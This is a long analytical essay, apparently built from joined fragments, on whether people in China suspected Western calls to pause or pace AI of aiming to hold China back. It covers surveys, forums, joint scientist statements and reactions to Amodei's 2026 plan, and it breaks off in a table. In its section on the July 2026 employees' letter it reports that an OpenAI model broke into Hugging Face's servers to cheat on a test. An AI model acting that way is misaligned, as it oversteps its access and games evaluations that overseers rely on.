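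Dong applied the same reasoning to everyone else, arguing that Europe emphasized ethics because it had experience regulating data, and that China challenged Western dominance by calling AI safety a "global public good". Dong also said that companies picked safety tests that suited their own methods, and that philosophers and economists warned of the dangers their own disciplines studied.

This is a mild and general form of suspicion. Dong did not claim that anyone had invented the danger or wanted to slow China down, and the column calls technical research, safeguards and international cooperation essential. The theory that everybody's idea of risk serves somebody's interests gives no special reason to distrust the pause letter's signatories. But a Chinese reader who accepted it would probably ask who stood to gain from any American warning.

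Other scholars have criticized the United States for caring too little about the dangers of AI. In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, an article on AI rivalry in President Trump's second term, Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025) described American policy as removing ethics from AI, minimizing regulation and making sanctions more systematic. Their criticism is hard to reconcile with the idea that Washington uses safety as a pretext. They still saw plenty of room for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

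Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, objected to comparing AI with nuclear technology. They argued that the comparison ignores real differences in how the two technologies work, and that thinking of China and America as a new Cold War pair leaves out every other country. In 2023, Liang had recommended learning from the non-proliferation agreement, so Chinese scholars disagreed about a comparison that Western advocates of restraint often use.

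The clearest case of scholars suspecting a call to pause came in 2026, when Fudan University researchers questioned Anthropic's motives. The university also published their detailed criticism of the company's two "red lines", which rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. They argued that these limits mainly protect people in the United States and do not cover military and intelligence work abroad. This gave them a specific reason, which Chinese readers of the 2023 letter did not have, to doubt that the company's idea of safety included foreigners.

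According to a paper from CISS, Tsinghua's security centre, the two governments distrust each other so deeply that people may see strategic competition even in well-meant proposals to cooperate. The paper does not identify anyone who reacted to the pause letter in this way.

### Joint statements with Western scientists

Chinese experts talked about the dangers of advanced AI much more in 2023 than before. Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China*, published that October, found that these risks had become a common topic of expert debate. A few leading researchers had raised them as early as 2016, and more did so after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The Beijing Academy's annual conference, one of the country's two most important AI meetings, first included an in-depth discussion of the subject in 2023.

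That month, scientists from China and the West met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, who had both signed the pause letter, convened the meeting with the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the former Baidu executive Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University. Their statement, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives in English and Chinese, warns that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades".

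The participants did not ask for a pause, but several of their recommendations would restrain developers:

- Governments should require developers to register models above a certain level of capability, and should monitor large data centres.
- Independent auditors should check the safety and information security of the most advanced models.
- Governments should define "red lines" and be able to shut down any system that crosses them, including all its copies.
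- Leading developers should spend at least a third of their research budget on safety.

Under the English version, developers of the most advanced models should show "to regulators' satisfaction", during training and before release, that their systems will not cross the red lines. The Chinese version differs slightly, in that developers must show this to obtain the regulators' approval (批准). This is closer to licensing, and the Chinese scientists signed the text five months after Altman proposed licences to the Senate.

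Four of the 19 signatories worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published the pause letter, also signed. If the Chinese signatories had thought the letter was a hostile move, they would have had good reason to avoid a joint appeal with Tegmark.

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also co-wrote an article that month, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. Two other Chinese scholars, the public policy expert Xue Lan and the political scientist Gao Qiqi, were also co-authors, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. The authors warned that people might irreversibly lose control of AI systems, which could lead to human extinction. Xue and Gao sat on an expert committee that advised China's science ministry.

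### The same people after 2023

In February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris, some of these scientists launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the safety institutes that Britain, America and other countries had set up. Singer and colleagues name Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, as notable figures in its creation.

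The idea drew on contacts they had made abroad. At the Beijing Academy's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when Tegmark raised the prospect of a Chinese institute. At a conference in Shanghai the following month, Yao said of AI, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

The association brings together existing universities and research centres and represents China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not seem set up to test models itself. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it largely to gain a place in those discussions, although they consider the experts' own concern genuine. The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) reverses the order.

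Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were still organizing meetings with Bengio and Russell in 2026. In London that April, the participants in their fifth dialogue warned that small groups would gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability at which a model would be tested and its release delayed, and to write those levels into a legal agreement instead of relying on promises. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reproduces their statement.

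The scientists considered delays especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can't be recalled after release. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek release models this way, so the proposal would restrict Chinese developers as well as American ones. The proposal is therefore somewhat stronger evidence of sincerity than a general warning, though the burden would not fall on the scientists themselves.

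Later in April, Zeng and Xue appeared on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders. According to MIRI, Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and no practical method for doing so, while Xue complained that existing agreements on AI were fragmented. By September, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre, thought the two countries were beginning to agree that AI safety was important, and was urging them to use new government talks to manage shared risks.

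There is much less evidence on the superintelligence statement of October 2025. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, and Russell told The Decoder that it was not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Asia Times described the signatories as "mostly Western" and contrasted their worries with Chinese discussion of AI. That description does not show whether Yao, Zeng or other Chinese scientists signed.

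### Public statements and private beliefs

Logogram explains that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the party's guidelines in public, and sometimes repeat a message officials have given them. But they have considerable freedom before the leadership settles on a view, and what they say then gives some indication of what they think. In the spring of 2023, state newspapers were publishing both supporters and opponents of a pause, which suggests that the leadership had not yet decided.

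Logogram considers it unlikely that Chinese scientists talk about safety to make foreigners believe that China is being careful, because most of the statements it examined were in Chinese, and many came from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Zeng's interview with a Shanghai newspaper fits this pattern, but the joint statements with Western scientists do not, because they were written partly for governments and the press abroad.

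Logogram gives more weight to another motive: some experts may discuss AI risk because it places them among the world's farsighted scientists, especially if they came to the subject recently and say little of substance about it. This motive applies less to Huang, who had been writing about AI risk since 2015, than to someone who only added their name to a list.

Caution may also partly explain the experts' silence about American motives. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, an AI Frontiers study of more than 60 mainland media sources, found that these outlets usually presented recent Western essays on AI safety as credible but often avoided the subject of US-China competition.

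The signatories also don't represent Chinese AI research as a whole. In October 2023, four Chinese scholars put their names to the joint statement and four to the article on managing AI risks, but Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are on both, so only six people were involved. Singer and colleagues describe the founders of the safety association as internationally connected. People with foreign colleagues and invitations to Oxford are probably less inclined than other Chinese researchers to be suspicious of a Western appeal, and they are much easier for foreigners to find.

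By June 2025, Zeng had warned the UN Security Council about extinction, Yao had told an audience in Shanghai that AI might eliminate humanity, and the Chinese safety association had existed for four months. Some Americans have still mistakenly assumed that nobody in China was worried. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, told a congressional hearing that month that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks of AI.

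## Surveys and studies of online discussion

No 2023 survey turned up that asked a representative group of Chinese people about the suspicion, so it is unclear how common it was beyond executives, professors and newspaper editors. Zeng Yi and three colleagues ran the nearest thing, an online questionnaire about the pause letter that 566 people answered within a week.

### Zeng's questionnaire

Two research centres where Zeng works ran the survey and counted the answers received by 4 April, six days after most people first saw the letter. Respondents answered anonymously and came from most of China's provinces. They probably knew more about the subject than the average person, since 92% had already heard of "giant AI models" and 85% had at least occasionally used a product based on one.

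The table shows the percentages that Zeng's team published in *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* and the number of people each one implies.

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% | 155 |
| Supports a six-month pause on all large-model research | 5.65% | 32 |
| Does not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
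| Does not believe a pause would work | 29.51% | 167 |
| Not explained | 6.88% | 39 |

The four published answers add up to only 93.12%, and the team does not explain what the other 39 people said. They may have had no opinion. The missing answers matter because supporters of either kind of pause outnumbered opponents by only 14 people, 187 to 173. Another 167 thought a pause would have no effect, and together with the opponents they made up about 60% of respondents.

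Respondents agreed much more about regulation. When the questionnaire asked whether a framework for ethics, safety and governance should be mandatory for every large model used in social services, 90.81% said yes, as did 82.66% of those who opposed the pause. The question was easy to agree with because it did not mention what the rules would require or cost. Still, most opponents clearly did not think worrying about AI safety was foolish, and they could have welcomed Chinese rules while distrusting an American letter.

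People who worked on large models had the most to lose from a pause. Among them, 45.71% opposed it, a higher share than in other fields, but 81.43% wanted mandatory rules. These percentages are consistent with a group of 70 people, of whom 32 opposed the pause and 57 wanted the rules. If the group was that small, a few different answers would have changed the percentages noticeably.

One passage in the published summary reverses the first of these figures and gives 45.71% as the share of the pause's opponents who were large-model practitioners, which would make the opposition look like an industry campaign. This is almost certainly a mistake, because 45.71% of 173 opponents is not a whole number of people, and a later passage gives the figure as a share of practitioners. If there were 70 practitioners, 32 of them opposed the pause, less than a fifth of all opponents.

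### The reasons respondents wrote

Respondents could also explain their answers. The published summary lists no accusation that the letter was aimed at China. Supporters of a pause wrote that nobody could explain how models such as GPT-4 worked or be sure of keeping them under control. They feared misuse and unemployment, and some feared that AI would enslave or destroy humanity. Others thought that development had moved too fast for the government to regulate.

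Rivalry between countries appears once, as a reason to support a pause. According to the summary, 0.15% of participants thought that large models were dangerous "as a tool of competition between nations" and that current development was not rational. They were worried about the race itself and did not blame the people trying to stop it.

The 0.15% figure can't be a share of the 566 respondents, because a single respondent would be 0.18%. The team may have counted remarks instead of people, since one remark in about 670 would give 0.15%, but the summary does not explain the figure. Either way, it probably represents one comment.

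Opponents and doubters mostly wrote that large models did more good than harm, that China could develop and regulate them at the same time, or that nobody would really stop. Some thought the technology was overrated, did not believe that large models led to real intelligence, and wanted the country to invest less in them.

In the most distrustful remark, a respondent said that calling for a pause was "just a show", which comes close to accusing the callers of an ulterior motive. But the respondent added that stopping for six months would not change anything. A pause could only hold China back if it changed something, so the respondent was probably accusing the callers of posturing.

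A few respondents also warned against "malicious competition", which they thought would lead to monopolies and secrecy. The summary does not connect this warning to any company or country, though a critic of OpenAI could have made the same one.

### What the sample can and can't show

The summary lists no question about why people thought the letter was written. People explaining why they opposed a pause could have answered without mentioning a suspicion they held. The team also grouped the written answers by theme and quoted only some of them, so it may have left out an isolated accusation.

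Zeng had a personal stake in the result because, as he told Shen, he had signed the letter. People who thought the letter was an American trick might not have wanted to answer a questionnaire from one of its signatories, if they knew he was behind it. But the team published plenty of opposition, including the remark about a show, so it did not report only support.

The method of collecting answers is a bigger problem. If the 566 people had been a random sample of some larger group, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 4 percentage points:

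1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 566) ≈ 0.041

Even then, the 2.5-point gap between the two camps would have been too small to show whether more people in that group supported or opposed a pause. But the formula measures how much results would vary across repeated random samples from the same population, so it applies only if chance alone decided who took part. Here people chose whether to click on a link they came across, and the summary does not describe how the team spread the link.

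Suppose, for example, that only 20% of Chinese people who had heard of the letter supported a pause, but that supporters were twice as likely as everyone else to fill in the questionnaire. The survey would then show 33% support, which is what Zeng's team found. With 50,000 respondents and the same difference in response rates, the formula would give a margin of error of less than half a percentage point, but the result would be just as wrong.

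The survey therefore can't show what share of the Chinese public supported a pause, let alone what share suspected it was meant to hold China back. It does show that informed Chinese people disagreed about the letter in its first week, and that many of them could explain their views without mentioning America.

### Students in Beijing a year later

A later survey recruited people more carefully but from a much narrower group. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities whether they would support a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI systems. About 35% agreed, 43% disagreed and the rest were neutral or unsure. American polls that Corvino and Li use for comparison found 51% to 61% support, depending on the pollster and the wording.

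The students' question also covered Chinese laboratories that were still catching up, which the pause letter would not have affected. Corvino and Li did not ask about the motives of people who wanted a pause either.

Corvino and Li did ask the students whether AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 61% thought it would not. People who regarded American talk of safety as a trick would probably not put much trust in such cooperation. But the researchers warn that respondents in an authoritarian country may give the answer they think is expected. Support for cooperation matches the government's position, and although the responses were anonymous, the students had to submit their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment.

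Corvino and Li also cite a December 2023 Nikkei article for the view of "some observers" that Western "AI doomerism" may be an attempt to hinder technological progress in the Global South. This closely resembles the suspicion that calls for a pause were meant to hold China back, but Corvino and Li do not identify any of the observers as Chinese, and the supposed victim is the developing world as a whole. They suggest that such feelings could make developing countries more receptive to what Beijing says about AI.

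### Forums and blogs in 2023

Anonymous users have less to lose than an executive or a professor, so an accusation would be more likely to appear on a discussion site. Zhihu and Weibo are the obvious places to look, and Chen and Ni found climate sceptics on Zhihu alleging a Western conspiracy. Web searches for 2023 discussions of the pause letter returned no pages from either site. Zhou Hongyi posted his reply to the letter on Weibo, so the searches missed at least some discussion. Their lack of results is not evidence that Chinese internet users trusted the letter.

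Only one dated Chinese forum thread from those days turned up, on FishC, a site for people learning to program. Late on 29 March a user posted the Future of Life Institute's letter with a Chinese translation and remarked that its language was very strong. Four people replied. One seemed to find it odd that anybody could review themselves, perhaps thinking of AI companies writing their own safety rules. Another wrote that the thinking was far-reaching, a third that the future was promising, and the fourth posted only "My view is:". None of them mentioned America or China's position in AI.

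A more revealing text is *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023). Someone using the name Lao Mein, who wrote as a Chinese person living in China, posted it in English on 25 April on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk meet. Foreigners had seen new Chinese AI guidelines as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to limit AI. Lao Mein thought this was wishful thinking and that people in China were talking about how badly Baidu's chatbot compared with ChatGPT.

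Lao Mein explained why an AI treaty would fail by imagining a Chinese scientist recommending one to a friend in the Politburo, the party's top leadership. The scientist has to admit that a few fringe Americans are asking for limits on AI "right as they are doing their hardest to cripple our own AI development", but assures the friend that the Americans are acting in good faith and have even promised not to widen their lead.

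Of the texts found from 2023, this speech comes closest to accusing people who called for restraint of wanting to hold China back. The joke works only if the promise of good faith sounds ridiculous. The speech also connects the calls for restraint with American efforts to hold back Chinese technology, a connection the newspapers and executives did not make. But Lao Mein never directly claims that the scientists asking for a treaty were part of those efforts. The word "they" refers first to the scientists and then to the United States as a whole, and Lao Mein's point is that a Chinese official would laugh at the proposal. The speech is one person's guess about how officials think, written for foreigners under a pseudonym.

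Readers of the post disagreed about how typical it was. One complained that it contained almost no evidence, such as links to Chinese newspapers. Another, who had not lived in China since 2015, had recently given an interview about AI safety to the Chinese magazine *Sanlian Life Week*. According to this reader, the interview had more than 100,000 views on WeChat, the country's main messaging app, and only positive comments.

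A Western commenter who had done business in China wrote that people there used to dismiss Western ideals as hypocrisy, but now tended to think that young Westerners sincerely believed in ideas that could never work. Someone with the newer attitude would reject the pause letter as naive and would not need a hidden motive to explain it.

Indifference may have been more common than either attitude. In a reply that also seems to be by Lao Mein, the writer describes telling coworkers about AI risk. They usually found it interesting, said they would consider changing jobs if a company working on the problem paid well, and went back to what they were doing.

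### Missing references to China

Researchers have since studied how Chinese websites treat American writing about AI more systematically. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, examined 61 mainland Chinese sources for AI Frontiers in 2026. They discussed four American essays, published between 2024 and 2026, that predicted AI far more capable than people within a few years:

- "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to preserve its dominance through a huge government AI project
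- "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, on how countries might deter one another from building such systems
- "AI 2027" by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, a scenario about a race between America and China
- "The Adolescence of Technology" by Dario Amodei, on the dangers of powerful AI and how to guard against them

The four gave Chinese readers far more grounds for suspicion than the 2023 letter did, though none is mainly a call for a pause. Amodei supports chip controls against China and describes the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. Yet the day after his essay appeared, the popular WeChat account AI Era published an earnest summary of it and described him as "gentle and elegant".

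Duff classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay. Neutral coverage doesn't show agreement, since a writer can summarize an argument faithfully without believing it. But if Chinese technology writers had generally seen American warnings as a trick, more of them would probably have warned their readers.

Many of those readers never learned what the essays said about their own country. Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it, nearly all in passing. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay. The difference may partly reflect the subject, since "AI 2027" is a story about a race between the two countries and is hard to retell without mentioning both.

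Some of the omissions were plainly deliberate. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". AI Era's timeline of "AI 2027" omitted every event involving China.

Duff thinks that writers and editors probably made these cuts without orders from the state. The original essays remained freely accessible in mainland China, and some Chinese sources did discuss the hostile passages. Writers who expect trouble over a subject can avoid it by leaving the subject out. Duff also suggests that the passages may have been cut because readers of technology news care more about new technology than about geopolitics.

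Under either explanation, silence about rivalry is weak evidence of trust. Suppose 20 of 100 Chinese writers suspect an American author's motives, but 16 of them find the subject too risky or too dull to write about. Readers will see four accusations, the same number as if only four writers were suspicious and all of them spoke up. The cuts may also reduce suspicion among readers, because someone who reads Amodei only in an edited translation has less reason to wonder what he wants.

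Self-censorship explains less about 2023. Fear of the censors may have kept some people quiet, but it can't easily account for everyone's silence. The pause letter and the extinction statement do not mention China or the party, so editors had nothing dangerous to remove, and accusations against Americans were not off limits.

Chinese internet users can be much blunter than the technology press. In a Zhihu discussion of "AI 2027" that began in April 2025, many people objected to the essay's portrayal of China as the enemy, and some dismissed the forecast as close to science fiction. A few suspected that it was written to influence American policy. They were questioning the motives of Americans who warn about AI, though this forecast openly describes a contest with China. Similar remarks about the pause letter may well appear in Zhihu threads from 2023.

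### Enthusiasm for AI

Opinion polls consistently find that Chinese people are more positive about AI than Americans are. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of respondents in China said the technology's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026). Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% in China saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% in the United States. In Zeng's earlier questionnaire, 86% expected large models to affect society positively, including many who wanted a pause.

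The polls may exaggerate the enthusiasm, because people who hear fewer complaints about a technology will probably think better of it. The New York Times reports that Chinese censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and that state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines.

Enthusiasm for AI can also come from anxiety. Asterisk traces Chinese attitudes partly to the 1990s, when state companies laid off tens of millions of workers while other people suddenly grew rich. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes the result as a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush towards every new opportunity because they fear it will be their last. In 2023 more than 250,000 people in China paid for basic courses in AI. A poll on whether AI is beneficial can't distinguish people who love it from people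 who fear missing out, and either group could have opposed a pause without considering who had proposed it.

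## What is known of the motives behind the calls

Few people in China seem to have called the 2023 warnings a trick, though that does not show the suspicion was wrong. What the people behind the calls said and did provides a good deal of evidence that some of them had commercial interests, but very little that any of them designed their proposals to slow China down. The latter was no longer true in 2026, when the best-known American arguing for a slowdown was also openly asking his government to hold China back.

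### Musk's rival company

Elon Musk gave critics of the pause letter their strongest argument. According to Das, he had helped to found OpenAI and left partly because Tesla, his car company, had begun its own work on AI. Das also cites reports that ChatGPT's popularity made Musk furious and that he soon began hiring a team to build a competitor. In spring 2023 the press reported that he was buying AI chips. On 12 July, fifteen weeks after most people first saw the letter, he announced a new AI company, xAI.

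Two days later, in an audio discussion on Twitter, which he owned, Musk said xAI would build a "good" artificial general intelligence as an alternative to Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to DW's *马斯克：xAI将与推特、特斯拉密切合作* (2023). It would train its models on public tweets and might develop software with Tesla. If the laboratories had agreed to the pause in March, it would still have been in effect in July, and OpenAI could not have trained a successor to GPT-4 while Musk was setting up his company.

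Musk did not break the letter's terms by founding xAI, because the new company was not training anything stronger than GPT-4. But he clearly stood to gain from a halt, mainly against an American company. In March 2023 he was behind the leading developers, as Baidu and iFlytek were, and a halt to training the strongest models would have helped all three catch up. If Musk signed out of self-interest, his interest lay in a rule that also suited Chinese companies.

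At a technology conference in France that June, Musk said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had only wanted to put his opinion on record, according to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. Anyone using the letter to hold China back would have needed someone to obey it. But a signatory could also have said this to play down a failed campaign, or after signing mainly for publicity.

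In the July discussion, Musk said he had stressed the importance of regulating AI in recent talks with senior Chinese officials. A suspicious listener could see this as an attempt to slow Chinese companies by persuading Beijing to adopt strict rules. But Musk said he had also pushed for meetings with White House officials, which makes it more likely that he wanted regulation in both countries. He is the source of both claims, and Tesla's factory in Shanghai gave him a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing.

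Musk's motives, even if fully known, would not explain the letter, because he was one of thousands of signatories and, according to Max Tegmark, played no part in drafting it.

### Rules that suit large companies

Western critics have made a similar charge against the big AI companies, saying that they talk about danger to win rules only they could afford to follow. Techdirt made this charge in 2023 about the licences Altman proposed. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn accusations of "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends its regulator to its own advantage.

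By then, as Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Anthropic was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a possible market of $30 trillion. It had also made a profit two quarters in a row. A leading company has an obvious interest in keeping things roughly as they are. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

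Karpf's objection did not depend entirely on Amodei being dishonest. An executive can fear the technology and still find it easiest to believe in the rules that cost the company least. Karpf agreed that commercial competition could make AI more dangerous, and thought the current race was likely to lead to the worst outcomes. They disagreed over who should set the pace and whether companies should police themselves.

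These charges support part of the Chinese suspicion, since they are about people protecting a lead. But the rivals that licences would have affected most directly in 2023 were American start-ups and open-source developers working under American law. Chinese companies might have suffered too, even if nobody had aimed the rules at them.

### Evidence against a plan aimed at China

The pause letter called on all AI labs to stop, and its threshold would have affected the leading American labs first. Anyone in Washington who wanted to hold China back already had a much more effective tool, the export controls on chips.

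Many of the Americans most worried about China opposed a pause, though they should have welcomed it if it had been a good way to hold China back. Eric Schmidt opposed it, saying it would benefit China. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the extinction statement, told the American broadcaster NPR that a pause made no sense because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here."

Hinton took the danger seriously. He saw China as a reason the pause would fail, and nothing he told NPR implies that he saw the pause as a way of dealing with China. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, raised a related objection, calling the problem "sort of a collective action problem", meaning that everyone might be better off if all of them stopped but nobody wants to stop alone. He thought the letter was probably meant to start a conversation, Mollman reports.

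Of those who made these calls in 2023, Altman is the hardest to clear of the suspicion, because he told senators that America had to continue to lead. But he said so while warning that a new agency's rules might slow American companies, which would be an odd warning if the agency were meant to preserve their lead.

All this evidence consists of public statements and conduct, and people choose their words for an audience. No private letters or drafts turned up that would show what the organizers said to one another. A few signatories may have hoped to hurt China without saying so. But this seems unlikely, because the proposal appeared to help China and the best-known China hawks denounced it.

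### The opposite suspicion

Among the 2023 sources found, the clearest accusation about the motives behind the pause letter was aimed at China. Das argued that Musk and China would both like OpenAI to stop, Musk because he was trailing it and China because American restrictions on the latest processors made it hard for Chinese companies to build anything better than GPT-4. As evidence of China's difficulties, Das cited Baidu's cancellation of a public showing of its Ernie Bot, reportedly because the chatbot wasn't ready.

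The argument has two weaknesses. If Chinese companies lacked the chips to pass GPT-4, a six-month pause would not have given them those chips. Das also gave no evidence about the people accused. The Chinese signatories named in the article had given quite different reasons for signing, and Das attributed Baidu's interests to them because they were Chinese.

A Chinese writer who attributed the US Commerce Department's aims to Yoshua Bengio would be making the same mistake. In both cases the accuser works out who would gain and assumes the signatories wanted that result.

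Americans who expected the pause to favour China are easy to find in 2023, but there is little good evidence that people in China expected it to favour the United States. Of the Chinese texts found from that year, Lao Mein's imagined conversation comes about as close as any to expressing that view. Zhou Hongyi did not expect the pause to hinder Chinese companies, so he and Schmidt largely agreed on who would have to stop.

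Both sides could still fear the same pause without either misunderstanding it. The letter asked for a halt that outsiders could verify, but nobody had built a way to verify one. An American could expect a pause to help China, and a Chinese official could expect it to help the United States, if each assumed that their own country's laboratories would stop training while the other's continued in secret.

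Changing the author of the proposal would not remove this fear, but inspections might, because they would address both sides' worries. Readers with different expectations drew opposite accusations from the same letter, which shows how little anyone could learn about motives from its text.

The American version of the suspicion, that a slowdown would help China, persisted into September 2026. That month Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The piece appeared three days after the *Global Times* editorial that called the same plan an attempt to contain China.

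### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. A week earlier, the public had learned that an OpenAI model had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could move faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of that progress.

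Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories of the open letter were not yet asking anyone to slow down, but wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary. The full text, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, does not mention China, chips or an American lead. Its closest reference to rivalry is the signatories' observation that each company, and each country, is under pressure not to slow down alone.

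Several signatories gave their reasons publicly. Micah Carroll of OpenAI feared that in an international race "no nation will win". Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wanted countries to build the means for "credible, verifiable international coordination". Both described a problem that the United States could not solve without China, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to shut China out.

A sceptic could point to who signed the letter. In one count made on the evening of publication, Anthropic accounted for 546 of the 1,095 signatures from the three organisations with the most signatories, and Amodei himself signed. About one in ten of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with about one in thirty at OpenAI and one in fifty at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. A commercial motive would fit these figures, because Anthropic was ahead, but a sincere one would fit just as well, because Anthropic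 has long recruited people who worry about AI. OpenAI, which was losing ground to Anthropic, also endorsed the letter.

According to thezvi, only Musk's AI company, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously absent. Musk did endorse Amodei's essay in September. He had signed a far stronger demand in 2023, before he had an AI model of his own to slow down.

We found no Chinese accusation against the employees' letter. At the end of July, Hajdari (2026) found in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. That month, Beijing had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. China was thus building a forum for negotiating AI rules that Americans would not write.

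### Amodei's plan

Amodei's essay of 12 September was a much easier target. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as its own employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

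He described China as a necessary partner in the third step but also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", according to Castillo and Chan. Stan reports that he wanted Washington to ban the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop smuggling, and prevent Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. He also asked for action against Chinese laboratories that train their models on the output of American models, a practice called distillation.

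Amodei stated the purpose of these measures openly. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his view that they would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

Amodei and his company had taken this position before. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and urged them "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". The programmer Willison (2026) noted that Amodei had asked for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" shortly before the employees' letter appeared.

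In November, Amodei (2026) still supported both halves of the plan, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should pursue cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But he rejected a full stop to AI development as both impossible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

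Amodei thought the pause letter's proposal "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. His views are therefore poor evidence of the signatories' motives.

A person can consistently fear AI and want to keep China behind. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the best American laboratory is three months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it delays its next model by more than three months to work on safety, the Chinese laboratory overtakes it. With a twelve-month lead, it could spend nine months on safety and still be ahead. Someone who thinks that China must not come first, and also that American companies should slow down, therefore has a reason to want tighter chip controls, which could lengthen the American lead.

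Someone who cared nothing about safety would want the same controls as a sincere safety advocate. The two would act differently only later, when the advocate used the lead to work on safety and the other kept it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would allow more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". This may reassure Americans, but it gives Beijing almost no evidence of sincerity, since an insincere person could promise the same. Letting outside evaluators into the company is a bigger commitment, and Anthropic had begun doing it by November. The evaluators could tell Americans whether the company kept its promises, but they could not assure China that Washington would relax its controls.

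The difference between the two motives hardly matters to Beijing in the short run, because Chinese laboratories get fewer chips either way. If the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, asked Castillo and Chan.

### Chinese reactions to Amodei

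The *Global Times* answered within a day. Its editorial described the essay's "true agenda" as curbing China's AI, preserving American hegemony and keeping China out of global AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The *Global Times* then interviewed three Chinese experts, and People's Daily republished their remarks.

| Who | Main point | Kind of response |
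|---|---|---|
| *Global Times* editorial | The plan is a "Cold War playbook" for curbing China's AI | Accusation of motive |
| Xiang Ligang, technology commentator | Amodei asks for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead | Accusation of motive |
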